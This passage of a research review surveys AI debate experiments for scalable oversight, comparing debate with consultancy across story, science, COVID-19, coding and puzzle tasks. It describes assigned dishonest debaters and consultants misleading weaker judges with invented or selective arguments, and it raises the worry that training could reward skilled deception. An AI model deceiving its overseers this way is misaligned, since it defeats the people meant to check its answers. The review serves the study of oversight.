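2. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each version next to a stock reply that merely insists the other answer is better.
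3. This second model, called the preference model, gives a probability that the version's side is right.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the system throws the others away.

For example, in one story the narrator, Corrigan, meets Gorb, a man posing as an alien to get a job. A debater had to argue that Corrigan doesn't regard Gorb as a hero. One version of the argument pointed to Corrigan's immediate suspicion of a scam and his curt goodbye. The preference model gave it a log probability of −0.00015 (about 99.98%). Another version got −0.0476 (about 95.4%), so best-of-N kept the first. The procedure needed only a guess about what would convince the judge and never used the correct answer to the question.

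Some debaters used critique-and-refinement instead of best-of-N, or combined the two. A critic that has read the story writes several comments on a draft argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This made debaters more persuasive than no help did, but less persuasive than best-of-N did. With sixteen calls to the model, writing sixteen arguments and keeping one worked better than writing fewer and revising them. Khan and colleagues suggest that recognising a good argument is easier than writing a useful criticism.

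### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

If debate is for questions that nobody can answer, researchers need a way to tell whether debaters are improving that doesn't rely on knowing the answers. Khan and colleagues used the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side. Over $N$ questions, the win rate of debater $D_1$ against $D_2$ is

$$\omega_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the judge picks } D_1\text{'s answer to question } i\},$$

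where the bracketed term counts 1 when the judge picks that answer and 0 otherwise. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters argue each question twice and swap sides. The average over both, $\bar{\omega}_1$, measures skill rather than luck with the answer. If it is above one half, $D_1$ is the more persuasive debater.

Twenty debaters make 190 possible pairs, and running them all would have been expensive. The team used a Swiss-style tournament, a format from chess in which players meet opponents with similar records. After four rounds they had results for 40 pairs on 291 questions, and turned these into Elo ratings, also borrowed from chess. The ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ are numbers chosen so that

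$$\bar{\omega}_1 \approx \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

fits all of the observed win rates as closely as possible. Only differences between ratings mean anything, so the researchers set plain Claude 2.1, without best-of-N or critiques, at zero.

On this scale, averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 has a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 has −60. The predicted win rate of the stronger debater is

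$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(-60 - 141)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.5025}} \approx \frac{1}{1.314} \approx 0.76.$$

So GPT-4-Turbo should win about three debates in four. These two models never debated each other in the tournament, but similar versions did, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. GPT-4-Turbo won 75% of those debates on average across the three judges, according to the win rates that Khan and colleagues list.

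Language models often concede when they have to defend a false answer, even when their instructions forbid it. Just rewording one part of the consultant's instructions produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Tuning debaters directly for the judge's accuracy could reward this behavior. A debater that always conceded on false answers would produce perfect accuracy in a test, but it would be no use on questions where the model itself can't identify the false answer. Tuning for win rate avoids this problem because a debater that concedes loses.

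To find out whether persuasiveness favoured the truth, the team did need the answer key. They gave each debater one rating for when it defended right answers, $E^C$, and another for when it defended wrong ones, $E^I$. When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula becomes

$$\text{judge accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}.$$

The judge's accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If a more persuasive model were rated 100 points higher on both sides, its judge would be right as often as before. The judge is right 76% of the time when the rating for arguing the correct answer is about 200 points higher than the rating for arguing the incorrect one.

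### Accuracy with model judges

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the expert. The judge was either GPT-4-Turbo without the story or a person.

| What the judge had | Model judge right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Without an expert, the model judge was guessing. Consultancy barely improved on guessing, while debate closed about 60% of the gap to a judge who could read the story. The researchers had no human judges read the stories, but QuALITY's readers scored 89% on its hard questions. The experiment's questions were probably easier, because every reader without a time limit had answered them correctly.

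Roger's objection to consultancy applies here too. Because the team assigned the consultant's answer, the gap between 54% and 76% doesn't show that debate beats a consultant that can choose its side.

### Persuasiveness in debate and in consultancy

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each model debate itself on 400 different questions. The judge was right more often when the debating model had a higher rating. The trend also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, even though best-of-N had selected arguments to suit GPT-4-Turbo.

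In consultancy, by contrast, dishonest consultants gained more than honest ones as N rose, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues think this is because the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers but poor at defending false ones. Honest consultants therefore had little room to improve, while dishonest ones could use the extra samples to find misleading arguments.

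If this explanation is right, dishonest debaters should have had the same room to improve. An opponent presumably cancelled out the benefit, because a misleading quote is less useful when the other debater can supply the next sentence of the story. The 2018 proposal relies on this kind of effect, and there were weak signs of it in the NYU figures.

Other tests make it less clear that the arguing itself made judges more accurate. The team compared debates that contained only quotes, only prose, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with prose alone, because any free text gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. The 2022 NYU studies had found much the same with human judges. Khan and colleagues still kept the prose because it was more natural for people to read and closer to how they would use the models in practice.

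More rounds of debate didn't help either. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. In longer debates, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate and weaker judges got worse. Three rounds was simply the shortest debate in which each side could attack the other and then defend itself. If the gain came mainly from exposing lies through rebuttal, accuracy should have risen once the rebuttals began.

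One possible explanation is that the honest debaters kept missing their best quotes, so extra rounds mostly helped the other side. Another is that the judge already gets most of the benefit of debate from seeing the evidence two opponents choose for opposite answers. This mechanism would still be useful, but it is much simpler than the long chain of claims and replies in the 2018 theory.

### Human judges

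The team recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a company that supplies paid annotators, at $35 an hour. The judges spent a week practising on 24 easy questions, with the answers shown afterwards, and another week on 24 hard ones without answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They didn't select by accuracy, since that would have required an answer key for the hard questions. They later found that the judges who agreed most with the others also tended to be the most accurate.

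These 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions in the final test, and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The difference was clear in the static versions (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). The sample is also effectively smaller than 953, because many judges answered the same 47 questions. But the team had already run several smaller trials with other questions and settings, and debate did better than consultancy in every trial that compared them. That makes a lucky result much less likely than in the NYU study.

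The 60% baseline is less reliable because it comes from a separate test on 24 other questions. Some of the 28-point gain over having no expert could come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

Letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. The researchers found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had listed the judge's questions among the possible reasons their 2023 debates worked when the 2022 ones hadn't. This result counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because skilled people may give better answers to a judge's questions than GPT-4-Turbo did. When a model asked the questions and judged the debate, accuracy fell slightly.

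Human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. They gave each answer a probability of up to 95%, and in debates they were, if anything, underconfident. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of static debates, and they were right in 94% of those. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to at least 95%. Model judges were overconfident, so their probabilities were less reliable than those of human judges.

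The researchers read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of those debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 74% of those consultancies, the judge couldn't get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. NYU's researchers had found the same two leading causes of judges' mistakes in debates and consultancies between people, so neither seems to be specific to language models. In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

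The evidence that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate is much weaker for human judges than for model judges. The team tested only two weaker debaters with human judges, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). Human judges were clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo than with either of these, which fits the trend. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though those are 139 points apart and GPT-4-Turbo is only 62 points above Claude. People and models evidently find different things persuasive. For human judges, the study supports a difference between one good debater and two weaker ones, but not a smooth trend.

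### What follows for the 2018 assumption

The central claim of the original proposal was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But training rewards debaters only for winning, so it also has to improve honest arguments more than dishonest ones. If it improved both equally, debates would become more eloquent but verdicts would be no better. If it improved dishonest arguments more, training would make debate worse, as optimisation did with consultancy. Khan and colleagues are the first in this line of experiments to measure which kind of argument benefits more, and in their setting honest arguments did.

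The researchers call this "weak evidence" that the best possible play would lead to true answers, and there are good reasons to accept that description.

One reason is that developers had trained the models in ways that encourage honesty, which handicaps whichever copy has to defend the false answer. Concessions by that copy probably don't explain the trend on their own, since selecting for persuasiveness removes them and should make the liar harder to beat. A more worrying possibility is that these models didn't know how to lie well. A model that was willing to deceive and practised at it might gain more from optimisation than its honest opponent, but nobody tested such a model.

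The quote checker also stopped the dishonest debater from using its best option, which was to invent a plot. Judges can't see the story, so without checked quotes they have no way of recognising an invention. Their accuracy fell when the team removed the quotes. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates on other subjects to need something similar, such as experimental data in physics, but many important questions have no text that a program can search for an exact match. Some of what a strong model has learned may not be written down in any source it could cite.

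The only advantage that the debaters had was access to the story. In the comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and a judge of the same model, the judge could follow any argument the debaters could make. Future systems may be better reasoners than the people supervising them, and quotes won't help a judge who can't understand why they matter. (The team's own attempts without a hidden text mostly failed.)

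The optimisation method also limits the result. Best-of-16 can only choose among arguments that the model would have written anyway, and GPT-4-Turbo stopped getting more persuasive beyond 16 samples. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself through many thousands of rounds of reward, and may produce tricks that 16 samples would almost never include. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on winning arguments from the NYU debates, but this trained it to imitate people instead of rewarding it for winning, and it became only slightly more persuasive.

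Finally, the range of skill was narrow. By the formula above, the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo would beat plain Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time, a real advantage but far smaller than the gap between a person and a superhuman debater. The twenty debaters also came from only four models, and the choice of model mattered most. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotes and fewer fake ones, so part of the trend may just be that better models are better at following the rules and finding evidence. The trend could level off or reverse once debaters no longer make elementary mistakes.

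The protocol was also looser than the 2018 original, in which the debate was supposed to narrow until the judge had to check only one small claim. In this experiment, judges read and weighed a whole transcript. The results therefore give some support to the idea that competition between debaters can help a judge find the truth, but they don't test the complexity-theory argument for why a weak judge might be enough.

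### Reception

The paper won a Best Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and was one of the talks there on 23 July 2024, according to the conference's programme page, *Oral 1A Alignment*.

Irving told Quanta Magazine that experiments like this one were steps in the right direction, but he noted that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was what they knew, and that other tasks would need a different kind of advantage. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that the test questions, unlike many real disputes, had clearly right and wrong answers.

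The same article wrongly described the debaters as specially trained in persuasion, which made the result sound closer to the 2018 proposal than it was. The paper's title probably encourages similar misreadings, since it states as a general rule what the team found for one kind of question, with checked quotes and a story the judge couldn't see.

The team published its code and several pages of practical advice for other groups. They recommend giving both sides the same instructions, using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, and judging some debates oneself. They had noticed many of the debaters' bad habits, such as repeating quotes and ignoring the opponent, only by reading a lot of transcripts. This advice gave later groups some of the practical knowledge they would otherwise have had to learn from a colleague or work out themselves.

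## Experiments in which the judge sees what the debaters see

Since the experiments with hidden stories, several groups have run debates in which the debaters' main advantage is skill or general knowledge. Debate still tends to beat a consultant who has to defend a random answer. It is much less clear whether debate beats simpler kinds of help, or no help at all.

### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

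*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported the broadest test. Irving had led a team at DeepMind but wasn't among the paper's eleven authors. The researchers turned nine sets of questions into choices between two answers and sampled 128 questions from each.

| Kind of task | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation |
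| Text only, nothing hidden | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (formal logic); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GPQA without the explanation |
| Text and images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college subjects) |

In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each judge also answered the questions alone, which provided a baseline for testing whether debate helped.

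On the hidden-text tasks, the results resembled those of earlier studies. Debate beat consultancy, and every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. But all the judges did best when they could read the article.

On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over answering alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
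|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so had little to learn. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the fairest tests of a weak judge with strong debaters, and they show a small benefit or none. A p-value of 0.037 isn't strong evidence when the team made so many comparisons. The image questions don't settle the matter, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it had to judge copies of itself. (The paper also contradicts itself on whether debate beat consultancy significantly there.)

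The researchers read 24 of the text-only debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, where the judge has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements. In eleven of the twelve, the judge made a logical error of its own. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning and the judge had failed to act on it, so even a fairly capable model couldn't reliably recognise a good refutation.

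The other twelve debates used questions from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in whatever way suited the false answer. The Parrish team had noticed the same problem with questions about a story's mood.

Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. That trend also looked weaker in the DeepMind team's study, which rated five debaters on an Elo scale. On hidden-text tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On text-only tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill.

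Several other changes made little difference. One round of debate worked as well as three. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to make debaters more persuasive without making judges noticeably more accurate. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, and a judge trained for the task might do better. This is a plausible explanation for the disappointing results, but they didn't test it.

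### When the AI can choose its side

The DeepMind team also responded to Roger's objection to consultants who have to defend a random answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. For open debate, they identified the debater defending the answer it would have chosen and treated the other as an opponent forced to argue against it. The AI's own choice was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of text-only questions and 71% of image questions.

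In open consultancy, judges mostly went along with the consultant, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Open debate made judges more sceptical. They caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which it chooses the right answer. Suppose that adding an opponent costs the judge $L$ points of accuracy on those questions and gains $G$ points on the rest. Overall accuracy rises only if

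$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.84$, the judge has to gain more than five points on the wrong answers for every point lost on the right ones. With $p = 0.71$, about two and a half points are enough. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate as in open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was the more accurate method.

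As AI systems get more reliable, it becomes harder for debate to raise overall accuracy. That isn't necessarily a reason to abandon debate. Oversight is meant to catch the cases in which the stronger model is wrong, and training that rewards wrong answers makes the model's mistakes worse. A judge who agrees with everything a reliable AI says will score well on accuracy without catching any of its errors.

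### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on biased judges, as requested in the 2018 proposal, by recruiting people with strong views about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). The team was based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, and included Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 NYU study.

The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that people had made the virus and that masks and vaccines didn't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and then answered again.

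This design only partly removes the hidden text. The debaters and consultants could cite a collection of web pages, some reliable and some not, that the judges couldn't see. The story experiments had used a program to mark genuine quotes, but this one didn't. Judges could, however, draw on what they had learned during the pandemic, whereas the stories had been new to them.

| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
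|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that final scores were ten points higher under debate than under consultancy overall, 15.2 points higher for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate added about seven points for both groups, and the gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether the effect of debate depended on belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

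The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general views were evidently a poor guide to whether they would be right about a particular claim. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who have opinions on a subject, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a bias that leads them to the wrong answer.

The way judges were selected also weakens the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They began only slightly more accurate, but careful people may learn more from an argument. This objection applies less to the seven-point rise within the debates than to the ten-point gap between methods.

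The published results also show how much depends on a consultant's honesty. Combining the figures for judges who were initially right and initially wrong, about 84% of verdicts were right when the consultant defended the truth, and about 37% when it defended a falsehood. If a consultant could choose its side, and chose the right one a share $q$ of the time, it would match the accuracy of debate when

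$$0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q) = 0.70,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.70$. By this estimate, any consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because a consultant tends to choose wrongly on harder claims, where judges are also easier to mislead. Still, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time on DeepMind's text-only tasks, so the threshold isn't a demanding one.

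Debate did make judges' confidence more trustworthy. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the debate judges and much better than the consultancy judges.

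The first version of the work used only AI judges for climate claims. Rahman and colleagues added human judges for climate in the version they published later in 2025, and reported an advantage for debate over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across both subjects. Since the COVID-19 gap was 10 points, the 4-point figure presumably comes from climate.

As a judge of COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time with no special instructions, about the same as people. When the researchers told it to play a person with one of the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, and told the debaters about this persona, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. It is hard to see why playing someone who may distrust vaccines should make a model better at checking claims about them, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

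### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro led from the universities of Buenos Aires and Genoa, comes closer to a pure test of knowledge. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no source text and argued from what the model had learned in training. The human judges were members of the public.

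The team wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Each topic had ten narrower questions, and a false general belief about the topic made the false answers more tempting. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably guess that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve through practice, as the NYU judges might have.

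Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The study has 507 human judgments, spread across five conditions. The percentages fit 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. If those counts are right, 38 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right after it.

The size of the rise is probably partly due to luck. The debate group started well below the score expected from guessing, and ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with samples this small, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

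But two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Judges' scores rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was significant on its own. Pooling all three groups, again with counts inferred from the percentages, gives about 324 judges and a rise from 48% to 59%. Ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen and is based on more people.

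Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. They had another group of judges read a debate on one narrow question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who read about policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the first question before the debate. This doesn't support the claim, because 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%).

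The researchers point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debates. But the confidence interval for the difference extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the two could differ a great deal. Correcting for many tests can hide a real effect, but even without the correction the p-value would be around 0.14, which is weak evidence. Transfer may well happen, but a larger experiment would be needed to show it.

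Combining judges' verdicts worked better than having the judges discuss them. When the team grouped judges and took a majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate barely changed accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

The same team had language models judge the debates, and the results varied widely.

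| Judge, with no belief assigned | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker models, which don't. Much of that contrast may just reflect what each judge already knew. People started near 50%, but most of the models could answer the questions before the debate, and a judge that starts at 93% can't gain sixteen points.

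Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold true or false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% after. This may be a poor imitation of human error. Mistaken people usually want to know they are wrong, but a model whose developers have told it to believe something false may stick to it because it is following instructions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did improve significantly when given the same instructions, by seven and ten points, so the title is also a little too broad.

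Gemma 3 4B's result is more worrying. With no assigned belief, it was right nearly three-quarters of the time before the debates, but did no better than guessing after them. A lack of room to improve can't explain that drop. The debates evidently led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

### A critic who is free to agree

Training with debate requires turning verdicts into rewards, which means deciding whether a model's own answer to an open task is right. Both debaters may be wrong about such a task. This problem did not arise in the studies so far because they used two answers, exactly one of which was correct.

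Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, dropped that guarantee and had debaters propose their own solutions to coding tasks and visual puzzles. Debate did worse than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. It failed worst on coding tasks when GPT-5-mini debated, GPT-5-nano judged, and both proposed solutions were wrong. In those cases the judge was right after 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. The researchers think that when two confident debaters answered each other's objections, the judge concluded that one of them must be right.

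They and a third researcher then moved to a different format. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes one solution and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the task, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic. Roger's objection doesn't apply because neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is false.

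The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers measured judges by macro-F1. For solutions the judge accepts, let $P$ be the share that really are correct, and let $R$ be the share of all correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for accepted and rejected solutions. The team preferred it to plain accuracy because a judge can get high accuracy by accepting everything when most solutions are correct.

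Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no effect. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues argue that this kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

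They trace the difference between pairings to two requirements. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't predict whether debate helps. Qwen3.5-122B solves 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, and gpt-oss-120B solves 8.7 points more than its judge, gpt-oss-20B, yet debate helped the Qwen judge a great deal and the gpt-oss judge hardly at all. Both requirements were met in three pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately.

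### The updated results with mathematics

In June 2026 the same researchers rewrote their public account of the work (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) as *When does debate help a weak judge?* and added competition mathematics. They now report gains on five of eight combinations of task and models and "no effect on the other two", though their results show no effect on three. The table gives macro-F1 for three formats. In the first, the judge sees only the proposer's solution.

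| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
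| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, because the proposer's explanations led judges to accept wrong solutions. This makes consultancy easy to beat. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success because debate scored six points above consultancy, but the judge did just as well with no arguments. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate scored more than 15 points above consultancy but only five above the solution alone. The gains on puzzles and on code with the larger Qwen models are large by either comparison, and are the best evidence so far that debate can help when the judge sees what the debaters see.

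The rewritten account also changes the main explanation, from the gap between critic and judge to the minimum ability a judge needs before debate helps. Under the first explanation, a better judge has less to gain from debate, whereas under the second, a better judge makes debate work. Both may be true, with judges in some middle range benefiting most. This would fit DeepMind's results, where debate hurt both the weakest judge and the strongest.

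However, a single minimum doesn't fit the gpt-oss judge, which did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in code. Elasky and colleagues say that the minimum depends on the subject. That is reasonable, but with only eight results, a minimum that varies by subject could explain almost any pattern. To test it properly, they would need to predict the results of new pairings in advance.

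The paper and the update also conflict somewhat on how judges use the critic's arguments. According to the paper, judges who benefit from the arguments treat them as claims to check. But in the update, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when it was wrong, a bigger drop than for either pairing that had failed on code. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers now suspect that judges mostly accept a critic's arguments without checking them when the critic happens to be better than they are. This would be good enough for grading solutions with an honest critic, but it would give little protection against a dishonest one.

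One commenter, apparently Julian Michael, raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, even if they have no skill. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One who accepts half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.5. One who accepts 90% gets about 0.64 on the correct solutions and 0.17 on the incorrect ones, an average of 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate doesn't improve their judgement.

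The researchers replied by checking the larger Qwen pairing in code. Its judge accepted 79% of solutions after debates and 86% after consultancies. That difference would shift a random guesser's score by about one point, not the 14 points they had found. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing in code, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two successful pairings in mathematics. The gains are real but smaller than the macro-F1 figures suggest.

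The commenter's other objection, that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, is harder to answer. He thought the format sounded more like an elaborate grader than a debate. The lack of any benefit from rebuttals supports him, since judges who saw nothing after the critic's opening statement did about as well as judges who saw the full exchange. Elasky and colleagues accept that the format isn't adversarial, and say they also want to test training in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their results so far show that a second opinion from a better model can help a weak judge, but they don't show that lying is a losing strategy.

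### As the gap widens

These experiments cover fairly small differences in ability. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the difference grows, using four games: Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), debate, a game about backdoors in code, and a war game. They were interested in nested oversight, in which each model in a chain supervises a somewhat stronger one.

According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels's team found that debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in Elo ratings, but that success rates fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. The ranking is mildly encouraging for debate, though the same Elo gap may not mean the same thing in such different games. The decline is probably more important, because it suggests that a gain of ten points with today's pairings of models is weak evidence about a judge who is much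 further behind.

### What explains the disagreements

Much of the disagreement comes from what debate is compared with. Both Kenton and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat a consultant assigned a random answer. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the alternative is a consultant who can choose its side or a judge working alone. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since debate beat both of these alternatives in the strongest pairings in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

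How much the judge already knows also matters. People who began near 50% accuracy on unfamiliar science questions gained about ten points, and people who began at 63% on COVID-19 claims gained seven. Models that could already answer most of the science questions had little room to improve and sometimes became less accurate. Very small models seem to be a separate case. Gemma 7B at DeepMind, Gemma 3 4B in the Buenos Aires experiment and Qwen3-4B at Palaestra all failed to benefit from debates in which they saw everything the debaters saw. Three teams using different tasks are unlikely to have found this by chance.

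Newer models may also explain why Palaestra's best results are so much better than DeepMind's. The judges that gained most in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and may be better at following an argument. But the format also changed, from an opponent that had to disagree to a critic that could agree, and nobody has tested old and new judges on both formats to separate the two effects.

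Other differences have no good explanation yet. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85% on the same science questions, but after reading the same debates, one lost six points and the other gained almost as many. It is also unclear whether people do better than models because they know less at the start or because they weigh arguments differently. Testing this would require questions that people and models find equally hard before the debate.

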